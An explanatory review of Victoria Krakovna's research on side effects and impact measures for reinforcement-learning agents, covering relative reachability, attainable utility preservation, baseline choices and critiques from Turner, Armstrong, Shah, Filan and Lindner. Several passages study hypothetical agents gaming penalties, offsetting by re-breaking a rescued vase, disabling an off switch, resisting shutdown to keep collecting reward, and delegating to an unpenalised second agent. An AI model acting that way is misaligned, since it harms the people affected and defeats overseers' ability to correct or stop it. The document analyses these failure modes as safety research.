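# Criticisms of Victoria Krakovna's research on side effects and impact measures, and what became of that research

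## What did Krakovna propose, and what was it meant to achieve?

Victoria Krakovna is a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. From 2018 to 2021 she helped lead AI safety research on side effects, which are changes an AI agent makes to its environment that its task does not require.

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, a reward function scores the results, and the agent learns whatever behaviour scores best. A reward function for carrying a box across a room can simply give a reward when the box arrives. But suppose a vase stands on the shortest path. If the reward function doesn't cover vases, an agent that walks straight through the vase scores as well as one that goes around it, and better if speed counts. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues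 used this example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the agent could also damage a lamp or a power cable, and a designer can only penalise specific kinds of damage that somebody has foreseen or already seen.

Amodei and colleagues thought a general remedy might exist because knocking over furniture is bad in almost any task. They also reasoned that the current state of a room or a city may already reflect what people want, so random disruption will on average make it worse. They suggested penalising "change to the environment" in general, but some tasks require change. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, a post introducing her work, contrasted the vase with an omelette. A cooking robot has to break eggs to make one, so the broken eggs are not a side effect.

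Krakovna's research on side effects was meant to help prevent catastrophes as well as small accidents like the broken vase. In May 2021 she told AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, that work on side effects pursues "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are complicated and hard to specify in full, she said, but a rule of thumb such as "have low impact" might be easier to capture. An agent with that rule might still fail to do what people want, but it would at least avoid catastrophe. Her example was a hypothetical AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and converts the Earth into paperclips. On her account, the loss of the Earth is the same kind of side effect as the broken vase. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, adds that hand-written prohibitions are likely to become less effective over time,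 because more capable systems will be better at finding the gaps in them.

### The penalty and its baseline

The basic proposal is to compute a number for how much the agent has changed the world and subtract it from the reward. Such a number is an impact measure. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper they revised substantially in 2019, gave the agent this total reward at each step:

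$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The state $s_{t+1}$ is the actual state after the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure $d$ quantifies the difference between them, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much that difference counts relative to the task reward.

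They preferred a penalty to a ban on irreversible actions because a ban would stop the agent from breaking eggs for an omelette, no matter how much someone wanted one. With a penalty, the agent would still make the omelette if the reward were large enough, but it would not break the vase just to save a few seconds.

Much of the later argument is about the baseline. The paper compared three:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began.
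- The *initial inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now had the agent done nothing since the start. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed a comparison with inaction in 2017.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be had the agent done nothing in place of its last action only.

The starting state is a poor baseline when anything other than the agent can change the world. If a person in the room eats a sandwich, the room no longer matches its starting state and the agent receives a penalty. The agent can score better by taking the sandwich away first. Krakovna calls this *interference*, which means stopping events that the agent did not cause, because they remove options. Both inaction baselines avoid this problem. The person also eats the sandwich in the comparison world, so there is no difference to penalise.

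### Relative reachability

Krakovna's deviation measure, relative reachability, starts from how easily the agent can get from one state $x$ of the world to another state $y$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs if it follows the policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions), and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor above 0 and no greater than 1. In a world without chance this is just $\gamma_r$ to the power of the number of steps on the shortest route. The agent's present state has reachability 1, and a state it can never get to has reachability 0. If the world has $n$ possible states, the penalty is the average of a loss worked out for each state $s$:

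$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\text{loss}(1) + \dots + \text{loss}(n)}{n}, \qquad \text{loss}(s) = \max\big(0,\ R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s)\big)$$

The measure is the average, over all possible states of the world, of how much harder each state is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. States that are easier to reach count as zero.

The penalty can be worked out for a made-up room with six squares in two rows of three. The agent starts at the top left, its goal is at the top right, and a vase stands between them. The agent can stand on five squares while the vase is whole and on all six once it is broken, so the room has eleven possible states. With $\gamma_r = 1$, only whether a state can be reached matters. From the baseline, where the agent has done nothing, it can reach all eleven states. If it walks through the vase, it can no longer reach the five states with a whole vase, and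 the penalty is $5/11$, or about 0.45. If it goes around, the penalty is zero.

Suppose the agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. The straight route takes two moves and earns 8 points, while the detour takes four and earns 6. Without a penalty, the agent takes the straight route and breaks the vase. With the initial inaction baseline, the straight route incurs a penalty of 0.45 times $\beta$ after each move, about $0.91\beta$ in total, so the agent takes the detour once $\beta$ exceeds 2.2. If the task changes so that the agent can earn the 10 points only by breaking the vase, it still does so as long as $\beta$ is below 8.8. Between those two values, the agent avoids breaking the vase needlessly but breaks it when the task requires it, although nobody has told it anything about vases.

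The method works only if such a window exists and the designer finds it. On AXRP, Krakovna advised starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful. She conceded that too large a step down could skip the window.

A discount factor below 1 makes the penalty depend on how long it takes to reach a state. Suppose the agent could glue the vase back together in ten steps. With $\gamma_r = 1$, breaking it would incur no penalty, because every state remains reachable eventually. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a whole-vase state that was two steps away before the accident is twelve steps away after it, so its reachability falls from 0.81 to 0.28, and this drop adds to the penalty.

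### The Box and Sushi experiments

In the talk slides *Measuring side effects*, Krakovna (2019) said that a good measure should apply across tasks, penalize greater damage more heavily, and avoid creating new bad incentives, such as an incentive to interfere. She and her colleagues tested for these properties in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares where the right behaviour is obvious.

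*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of tests by Jan Leike, Krakovna and others, includes the Box world, where a box blocks the way to the goal and the agent can move it only by pushing. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays forever. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. The agent gained 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move, so an agent with no penalty for side effects put the box in the corner.

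In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has an unrelated goal on the other side of the belt, which it can reach in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off. An agent with no penalty mostly leaves the dish alone, so the Sushi world tests whether adding a penalty makes the agent more likely to knock it off.

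Besides relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues tried a plain reversibility penalty, $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, which depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state. They also tried the deviation measure from attainable utility preservation (AUP), a related method by Alexander Turner.

| Deviation measure | Box, any baseline | Sushi, starting-state baseline | Sushi, either inaction baseline |
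|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | fails | passes, by accident | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP's measure | passes | fails | passes |

The reversibility penalty failed on the Box world because both routes are irreversible. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can push it back, but it then stands on the wrong side of the box and can't restore the starting arrangement. The penalty therefore reaches its maximum of 1 on either route, and the agent takes the shorter one. Krakovna's 2018 post called this the "what the hell effect": once a task has required one irreversible act, further ones add no penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Relative reachability penalizes pushing the box into the corner more heavily because that makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, while pushing it to the right makes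 only a few states unreachable.

The accidental pass on the Sushi world has a similar cause. The agent can never restore the starting state there, whether or not the dish is on the belt, so the penalty is always at its maximum and cannot affect the agent's choices. Krakovna told AXRP that this was an artefact of the gridworld.

Relative reachability and AUP's measure did best across all the tests when they used the stepwise inaction baseline. Most versions that used the initial inaction baseline did poorly in a further experiment, with a vase on the conveyor belt. Relative reachability without discounting also passed with the initial inaction baseline.

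These results are good evidence that the measures create the incentives they were designed to create, but little evidence of anything more. The agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. The experimenters also chose $\beta$ for each penalty by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that scored best on a hidden performance function, which encoded what the designer really wanted. Passing therefore shows only that some value of $\beta$ works, and a designer who could write down the hidden function would have little need for an impact measure.

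### Two variations on the same idea

Turner's method, AUP, uses goals in place of states. It takes a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be unrelated to the task, and penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue each of them. In the notation above, the measure is the average of $|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)|$ over the set, where $V_r(s)$ is the most reward of type $r$ that the agent could collect from state $s$. If each auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for reaching one particular state, this measure is very close to relative reachability. In work collected in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner was surprised to find that the method produced cautious but effective behaviour in gridworlds even when he generated the auxiliary functions at random.

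Because AUP's measure uses an absolute value, it counts gains in ability as impact too, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still defines the method that way. Counting gains mattered in one of the 2019 tests, where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With the initial inaction baseline, versions of both measures that counted only losses disabled the switch, while versions that counted every change left it alone. This is presumably because an agent that escapes shutdown has more options than one that did nothing and was shut down, and the loss-only versions don't penalize that gain. But Krakovna and colleagues noted that penalizing gains also discourages changes that people would welcome.

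With the future task approach, from the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a penalty, whereas relative reachability had posited one. They reasoned that side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same place afterwards. On this view, breaking the vase matters because the next task might be to put flowers in it. So the agent earns an extra reward for remaining able to do possible later tasks. Each task $i$ is to reach some goal state, every state is equally likely to be the goal, and a task that would take $n$ steps from the agent's present state is worth $\gamma^n$.

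On its own, this reward again gives the agent an incentive to interfere, for example by stopping someone from eating a sandwich, because an eaten sandwich can't be used in future tasks. The paper gives an example with two states, in which the world changes irreversibly from the first to the second unless the agent prevents it. Preventing the change earns more than allowing it whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$, where $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ are the probabilities that the future task is to be in the first or second state. If the two are equally likely, this condition always holds.

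The remedy is an imaginary reference agent. It starts the later task from the initial inaction baseline, the state the world would be in had the real agent done nothing, and the real agent collects the reward only once both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent $n'$, the task is worth

$$\gamma^{\max(n, n')} = \gamma^{n'} - \max(0,\ \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n})$$

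The term $\gamma^{n'}$ depends only on the baseline, which the agent cannot affect. The rest of the expression is the relative reachability penalty for that state. In a deterministic world, one without chance, the future task approach and relative reachability therefore give the same incentives. On AXRP, Krakovna described relative reachability, AUP and the future task approach as "different variations of the same idea", that of keeping options open, and said she found it reassuring to arrive at nearly the old formula from a new starting point. That is fair, but the reference agent serves the same purpose as the baseline in relative reachability, so the two formulas were always likely to be similar.

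The derivation also allowed an exact definition of interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the extra reward left, some behaviour earns more than the default behaviour, such as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method creates no such incentive in a deterministic world. Since $\max(n, n')$ is never smaller than $n'$, no later task can be worth more than $\gamma^{n'}$, which is exactly what an agent that follows the default gets for every task.

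In their gridworld tests, the exact method avoided both side effects and interference, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with only three boxes. An agent using a small neural network to approximate the method caused about one side effect per episode on that puzzle, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

The proof does not extend to environments with random events. An appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a room that a person may enter, with a 10% chance that the vase gets knocked over. The agent should not prevent this accident, but it also should not break the vase itself when the accident would not happen. If chance events in the reference agent's world are independent of those in the real agent's world, and there is no discounting, then doing nothing leaves the vase intact in both worlds with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Blocking the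 person raises this to 0.9, so the agent again has an incentive to interfere.

The agent needs a comparison in which chance events, such as whether the person was going to come in, are held the same. Krakovna and colleagues suggested fixing the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events. The real world has no seed to fix, and in 2021 Krakovna said she had not found a satisfactory answer.

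## What should the agent's impact be compared with?

In the 2019 gridworld tests, the stepwise inaction baseline did better than the initial inaction baseline mainly because of one environment. In it, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where it will fall off and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses none for moving during the 20-step episode. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and then leave it alone, and an agent with no impact penalty nearly always does so. But when Krakovna and colleagues added a penalty that used the initial inaction baseline, most versions led the agent to take the vase off, collect the points, and put it back on the belt to break.

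They call this *offsetting*, meaning the agent acts to cancel the effects of its own earlier actions. It happens here because in the baseline, where the agent does nothing, the vase falls and breaks. An intact vase therefore counts as an impact, and the agent is penalized for it at every step.

To see how strong the incentive is, suppose the reachability discount $\gamma_r$ is 0.9 and the agent, after the rescue, is three steps away from the state with the broken vase. The reachability of that state is then $0.9^3$, or 0.729, compared with 1 from the baseline, so the shortfall is 0.271. If the penalty is only this shortfall multiplied by $\beta = 10$, an agent that leaves the vase safe for the remaining 15 steps loses 2.71 points per step and finishes with about 9 of its 50 points. An agent that puts the vase back is penalized for shortfalls of 0.271, 0.19 and 0.1 as it gets closer to the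 broken-vase state, then loses nothing more and finishes with about 44 points.

No other value of $\beta$ helps. The agent already has its 50 points when it decides what to do with the vase, so under any positive penalty it does better by putting the vase back. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 89, it does better still by never rescuing the vase. This matches the experiments, in which discounted relative reachability scored zero even with the best weight tried.

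Relative reachability without discounting passed the test only because it ignores reversible changes. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent has no penalty to avoid.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, had already described offsetting in *Low impact*, an article for the website Arbital. In his example, people ask an AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the world's annual death rate where it would have been.

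The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and his co-authors introduced with AUP, removes this incentive. The agent is penalized once, when it lifts the vase. At the next step, its impact is compared with a world where it has already lifted the vase and then does nothing. The vase is safe in that world too, so doing nothing adds no penalty, while putting the vase back would be a new impact with its own penalty. Every version of the penalty that used this baseline passed the test.

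### Delayed effects

The simplest form of the stepwise baseline misses any harm that takes time to appear. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a high-rise. Just after the drop, the vase is still whole. By the time it hits the ground, the agent has taken other actions, and undoing only the latest of them would not save the vase, so the comparison world also contains a broken vase.

The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on. After each action, the agent simulates one future from its actual state and another from the state it would be in if it had skipped that action. The vase smashes only in the first future, so the agent is penalized for the breakage as soon as it lets go.

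Turner and his co-authors compared the two futures at a single later step, which leaves out anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every later step. They replaced the reachability of each state $x$ with a weighted average along the rollout:

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(s_k; x)$$

Here $s_k$ is the state $k$ steps into the rollout from $s$, and the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ add up to 1, with later steps counting for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and undiscounted reachability, an agent that puts a vase on a belt where it breaks two steps later receives 81% of the penalty for breaking it at once. If the vase takes 20 steps to break, the agent receives only 12%. A $\gamma$ closer to 1 makes the difference smaller.

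In 2019 Krakovna thought the stepwise baseline with rollouts was clearly the best choice, but by July 2020 she had changed her mind. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, posted on the forum LessWrong under the name Vika (2020), she used two examples to argue that rollouts fail when a task requires the agent to set a harmful effect in motion and the agent could still prevent the harm afterwards.

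In the door example, the agent must open the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will blow in and knock over a vase. The rollout includes this outcome, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, however, the default outcome of doing nothing is an open door and a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Closing it takes an extra step and doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. On AXRP, Krakovna added that the stepwise baseline would penalize closing the door, since that departs from the new default.

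In the red-light example, the agent drives along a straight road from A to B and earns a reward for arriving. It has to accelerate to start moving, and the car then keeps a constant speed unless the agent does something. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts the collision and the agent is penalized for it. By the time the car reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so it adds no further penalty, while braking would probably incur one. The agent therefore has an incentive to run the light.

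The initial inaction baseline gives the right incentive in both cases. It compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left home, the vase is whole, and the pedestrian is unhurt. The agent can therefore avoid a penalty by closing the door or stopping the car. Both actions are offsetting, since closing the door cancels opening it and braking cancels accelerating.

Offsetting can be good or bad, depending on whether the effect was part of the task's purpose. The agent took the vase off the belt to keep it intact, so it should not undo that. It opened the door only to get to the shop, so it should close the door afterwards. The stepwise baseline discourages both kinds of offsetting, which keeps the agent from undoing its task but also from cleaning up after itself. The initial inaction baseline encourages both kinds. This is the trade-off in the title of Krakovna's post. The starting-state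 baseline avoids it, but gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

Penalizing the agent when it opens the door has some merit. Turner had wanted an impact measure to penalize plans that would do damage if people shut the agent down halfway through, and a rollout does this. If someone switches the agent off before it closes the door, the vase breaks. This is a reason to discourage opening the door, but it doesn't justify removing the incentive to close it.

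Using rollouts can also mean that the agent is penalized for harm it was never going to cause. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, gave the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout assumes that the agent will do nothing after leaving the ground, so it leaves out any plan for landing. They suggested basing the prediction on what the agent would actually do next.

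### Can the task reward prevent bad offsetting?

Krakovna's fix was to return to the initial inaction baseline, which allows all offsetting, and to rely on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. In the conveyor-belt test, the agent received 50 points for removing the vase and kept them even if the vase later broke. She proposed rewarding the agent in every state where the task is still done, for example by giving it 1 point for each step in which the vase is intact.

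With the earlier numbers, an agent that leaves the vase safe now gains 1 point and loses $0.271\beta$ at each step. If the agent lets the vase break, it soon gains and loses nothing. Leaving the vase safe is better as long as $\beta$ is below about 3.7, so a range of weights again gives the desired behaviour.

Krakovna defended this as a sensible division of labour, in which the impact measure covers what the agent should not do and the reward specifies the task, which includes keeping the vase whole. By 2021 she regarded the original test as largely an example of a badly designed reward. An early version had rewarded the agent for repeatedly taking the vase off the belt, and she had fixed this by placing the vase where the agent could not catch up with it a second time.

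Daniel Filan, interviewing her on AXRP, doubted that the repair would work for the tasks people will want advanced AI to do. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, people will live longer and do many things with the extra years, and those things are why they want a cure. A designer would have to write all of them into the reward. Otherwise the AI might find the cure but make sure that nobody could use it.

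Yudkowsky's example shows why this objection is serious. A reward for every day on which a cure exists would stop the AI from destroying the cure, but the AI could still keep the death rate constant by other means and collect the reward. The repair works for the vase because the condition that the vase is whole is easy to describe and covers nearly everything the designer wanted.

Krakovna replied that she was not sure the repair was feasible for such tasks. She compared the cure with a nuclear power plant from one of Filan's test cases. The plant's pollution and the longer lives from curing cancer are both consequences of completing the task, but an agent should clean up the pollution and not undo the longer lives. She thought telling these effects apart might require information about human preferences.

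A designer could exempt everything that follows from the completed task. Yudkowsky had considered this and thought it allowed too much. His example was an AI that has to paint all cars pink and does it with self-replicating nanomachines. People noticing their pink cars is a consequence of the finished job, but so is the further spread of the machines.

Lindner and colleagues raised three more problems with Krakovna's repair:

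- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue the completed state despite its side effects.
- Many tasks have no single state that marks completion. The agent instead earns reward bit by bit as it works.
- An agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down.

The third is the most worrying because impact measures were supposed to make agents safer, and a one-off reward does not create this incentive. They concluded that offsetting was "still an unsolved problem" and that the field needed a new baseline.

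They suggested using a causal graph, a map of which events cause which, and letting the agent offset anything except the effects of reaching its goal. The agent could then close the door, because it opened the door before reaching the shop, but it could not undo the rescue of the vase on the belt, because the vase survives as a result of the agent completing its task. But the rule needs a correct causal graph and a task with a definite goal. It also seems open to Yudkowsky's objection, because the spread of the nanomachines would be an effect of reaching the goal, so the agent would not be allowed to offset it.

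As a fallback for cases where nobody can write a suitable reward, Krakovna's 2020 post proposed restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the agent rescues the vase, the comparison world also has a rescued vase, so putting it back no longer brings the agent closer to the baseline. Before the rescue, the agent can still offset its earlier actions. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real progress. If the agent earned a point for each step towards the shop, the baseline would restart with the door open. On AXRP, Krakovna called a reset of this kind "a bit hacky".

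### Armstrong's argument about time inconsistency

Stuart Armstrong made a different objection in a comment on Krakovna's post. He argued that the stepwise baseline makes an agent *time-inconsistent*, meaning it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. Its environment can repeatedly give it chances to trade reward for restrictions it should not need, so the agent can lose reward for no benefit.

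His example is a robot in a gridworld that earns a reward the first time it stands on a blue button. It also has an AUP penalty with a single auxiliary goal, standing on a red button. The robot earns no reward for reaching the red button, but it is penalized whenever a move changes how quickly it could get there. With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, moving from four squares away to three raises the value of that goal from 0.656 to 0.729, and the robot is penalized for the difference of 0.073. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three squares of the red one. A detour of 46 steps stays at least seven squares away, so it incurs a smaller penalty but earns a smaller, later reward.

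Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for a while without losing any time. The red button lies to the south, so during that time the robot can't reach it quickly from anywhere. The robot receives one penalty for the lost ability, then takes the direct route to the blue button without further penalty. This can score higher than either ordinary route. The robot has given up a move it never intended to make, purely to change what the penalty measures.

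The example reveals a real flaw, but it isn't a reason to prefer another baseline, because Armstrong later showed that the starting-state and initial inaction baselines have the same problem. He traced it to the deviation measure, which depends on the best the agent could do with the actions available to it. An agent that can change which actions are available can therefore change its penalty. Relative reachability also has this problem, because it uses the agent's best route to each state.

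Armstrong also found that redefining the problem does not remove it. If a designer described the blocked move as a fact about the world instead of a restriction on the agent, the agent would formally count as time-consistent, but it would still put itself in a position where it could not go south. Turner agreed that Armstrong had identified a key problem for impact measures, though he noted that an agent's willingness to limit its own abilities can sometimes be good.

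### What counts as doing nothing?

Both inaction baselines require a well-defined way to do nothing. A gridworld has one, because the designer includes an action that has no effect. Krakovna and colleagues recognized in 2019 that other environments might not. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The stepwise baseline then always compares the agent's impact with a world in which the car has crashed, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that the initial inaction baseline is no safer if the agent takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

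Krakovna gave a partial answer when a reader of her 2020 post asked whether an impact measure should judge if the baseline itself is good or bad. She replied that a baseline describes what happens by default, which need not be what should happen. If nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, that death is not part of the agent's impact. This is reasonable for events unrelated to the agent, but it works less well for the car, which crashes in the baseline only because the agent has stopped driving it.

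The obvious fix is a better default, such as following the road, but somebody then has to design a safe one for each task. Lindner and colleagues noted that this can be slow and is not always possible. It also brings back some of the hand-written specification that impact measures were meant to replace. Turner suggested training a less capable agent and using its behaviour as the default. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* assumes that the designer has a suitable default and leaves the choice of one to later work.

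By May 2021 Krakovna was no longer satisfied with any existing baseline. She told AXRP that doing nothing is not well defined in the real world. She also criticized the initial inaction baseline, which she had recommended the year before. It becomes less relevant the longer an agent runs, because the world in which the agent never acted becomes less like the actual one. The penalty also depends on how much time has passed since the agent started, which seemed wrong to her. She hoped that somebody would find a better baseline but thought it possible that no elegant answer exists, in which case designers would have to choose one that is "not too bad in practice". She was more confident about the deviation measure, and said she would be surprised if the best impact measure did not involve the agent's available options in some way.

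## Could an impact measure work for capable agents in the real world?

In the spring of 2019, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, asked LessWrong readers why so many of them doubted that impact measures would help. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* separated the possibility that researchers might never find a good measure from the possibility that a good measure would be of little use. He got answers of both kinds, including a list of worries from Krakovna.

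### Can a measure do without human values?

Impact measures were appealing partly because they might be *value-agnostic*, meaning that they need no information about what humans care about. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, and AUP seemed to work with random goals. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley and later head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, doubted that impact measures could stay value-agnostic. He argued that it is hard to combine objectivity (no dependence on human values), safety (no catastrophic outcomes) and usefulness (the AI can still do things people want).

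Shah first made the argument in a comment on Turner's *Towards a new impact measure* (2018), the post that introduced AUP. He noted that a constant penalty larger than any reward the agent could earn would meet all but one of Turner's proposed criteria but make the agent useless. AUP might have nearly the same effect. If almost every action made people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, it would also change what the agent could achieve, and the penalty would rule it out.

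He also used the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. If people had valued human superiority at games highly enough, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. An impact measure that doesn't depend on human values has to treat AlphaGo the same way in that world as in ours, so it either forbids a harmless program in our world or permits a disaster in the other. Turner later said that Shah's three criteria were about right.

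Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, made a similar point with a bucket of water. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and on the fastest route it kicks the bucket into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. Whether the robot can reverse the same spill depends on what people value about the water. If they only want a bucket of water, the robot can refill it. If somebody balanced the salts for an industrial process, the spill is hard to reverse. If the water is from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, the spill is impossible to reverse.

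Turner replied that the robot could just walk around the bucket. He said AUP was meant to stop an agent from taking away people's power to get what they want, and that this doesn't require deciding what counts as the same water. Armstrong answered that a robot can't always walk around. He argued that almost any action does irreparable harm by the standards of some conceivable goal, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. In his view, the robot should sometimes kick the bucket, and only human preferences determine when.

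The commenter Michael Cohen thought a value-agnostic measure could solve part of the problem. If the salt mixture is expensive to remake, spilling it sets back every goal the mixture would have served, so AUP should penalize that spill more than the spill of a cheap mixture. This seems right for the industrial water, but it doesn't help with the bath water, which is precious to one person and useless for almost every other goal.

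Krakovna agreed with Armstrong on the central point, but she thought impact measures could accommodate it. If there is a fire at the far end of the pool, the designer can lower the weight $\beta$ so that the robot kicks the bucket on its way to put out the fire. If the water is valuable, the designer can give more weight to states in which it is unspilled. She added that the designer could get those weights without asking anybody, because Shah and his colleagues had developed a method that infers preferences from the state in which the agent finds the world. For example, if a busy room still contains an intact vase, people have probably taken care not to break it.

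In her view, then, a measure doesn't have to be value-agnostic, as long as it needs less information about human preferences than *value learning*, the general project of teaching an AI what people want. Armstrong fully agreed. He said that people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact, so a measure needs only part of their values. He had already argued in *Simplified preferences needed* that earlier definitions of low impact, including his own, depended on someone deciding which facts about the world are important.

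Filan doubted that an impact measure would need much less human input than value learning. In a 2019 reply to Turner's question, he pointed out that running any computer that does important work changes the world in countless ways. Its heat moves the air and alters later weather, and people who wait for its results meet different people and have different children. A measure could rate these changes as low impact only if it described the world in nearly the terms people use to judge it. Supplying that description might take as much human input as value learning, and a designer who had it could use the learned values directly instead of an impact measure. Filan called this an impression more than a belief.

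By the time he interviewed her for AXRP in 2021, Krakovna agreed that a measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful. She was not certain that designing one would be easier than value learning, but she suggested that if one part of the reward function explicitly represents low impact, people can inspect that part separately, even if the agent learned it from human preferences. This is a reasonable benefit, but much smaller than avoiding the problem of human values altogether.

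### Air molecules and butterfly effects

In her April 2019 reply to Turner, Krakovna ranked *irrelevant factors* first among her concerns. She wrote that in the real world, a value-agnostic measure would mostly respond to things like heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules. If AUP's auxiliary goals were random, most of them would reward some particular arrangement of air.

In the eleven-state room described earlier, the relative reachability penalty was 5/11 for breaking the vase and zero for going around it. Now suppose that each state also records the position of every air molecule. Walking stirs the air, and the agent can never restore the arrangement there would have been if it had stood still. Whichever route it takes, it loses access to nearly all the exact states it could otherwise have reached. The penalty is therefore close to its maximum of 1 on both routes,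 so it gives the agent no reason to spare the vase.

An agent that cannot perceive air molecules would not have this problem, because all those states would look the same to it. But people care about some things that are hard to perceive, such as poisonous gas in a room. On AXRP, Krakovna said the description of the world should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference people care about. If somebody prefers green vases to red ones, the description must distinguish the colors, but it can ignore the molecules in the glass. She hoped to take such a description from inside a trained agent, though she had not tried to build this. A household robot's neural network would probably learn to represent objects like vases, and designers could define the impact measure over those features.

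Her second concern was *butterfly effects*, the large and unpredictable consequences of small actions. Taking a different route to work may change which people are born. If a measure counts such effects, no action has a low impact. People hold themselves responsible only for effects they can easily predict. But if a measure follows the same rule, an agent may use butterfly effects to get results that would otherwise be penalized. On AXRP, Krakovna described an agent that gives Charlie apricots for breakfast when he wants biscuits, because this will change how he votes.

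Donald Hobson, another commenter on Armstrong's post, suggested a rule that would catch the deliberate cases. A robot that moves around is as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one, so it can ignore the weather. But if it works out how to cause a hurricane by twitching its elbow, it must not do so. The rule is sensible for an agent that predicts about as well as a person. A much better predictor would foresee large consequences from almost everything it did, so the rule would again leave it with no low-impact actions.

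In 2019, the easiest remedy Krakovna could see was to limit the agent's ability to model the effects of its actions, which would obviously make the agent less useful. In 2021 she suggested rewarding agents for behaving in ways people can understand, since nobody would understand the agent's behavior in the apricot example. She did not know whether that would work, and she said the field had no good definition of a butterfly effect.

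Her third concern was that the world is *chaotic*, so each action leads to a future whose exact states no other action could reach. She did not expect this to be an obstacle if designers could find a set of goals that reflected what matters to people. Having an intact vase, for example, is a goal that becomes harder to achieve after the vase breaks, however the air moves.

Other agents create a further difficulty. *Towards a new impact measure* describes a dilemma that Turner had met in his earlier work. An agent that is responsible for everything that happens has an incentive to interfere, while one that is not responsible for what others do has an incentive to get them to do what it would be penalized for doing itself. AUP was meant to avoid this dilemma by measuring the agent's abilities instead of effects on the world. Armstrong objected that a capable agent might create or use a second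 agent that the penalty did not cover. The first agent's abilities could then stay almost unchanged while the second did whatever the penalty was meant to prevent.

Turner often answered objections of this kind by pointing to another part of AUP that blocked the bad plan. This did not reassure Shah, who argued that if a measure doesn't capture the underlying idea of impact, failing to think of a disastrous case is weak evidence that none exists. That seems a fair standard for a safeguard against agents that may be better than their designers at finding such cases.

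### Would a working measure matter?

Turner had asked his question because of a remark by Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on long-term risks. The fund gave Turner $30,000 in 2019. Habryka wrote the recommendation, but he thought work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of AI alignment.

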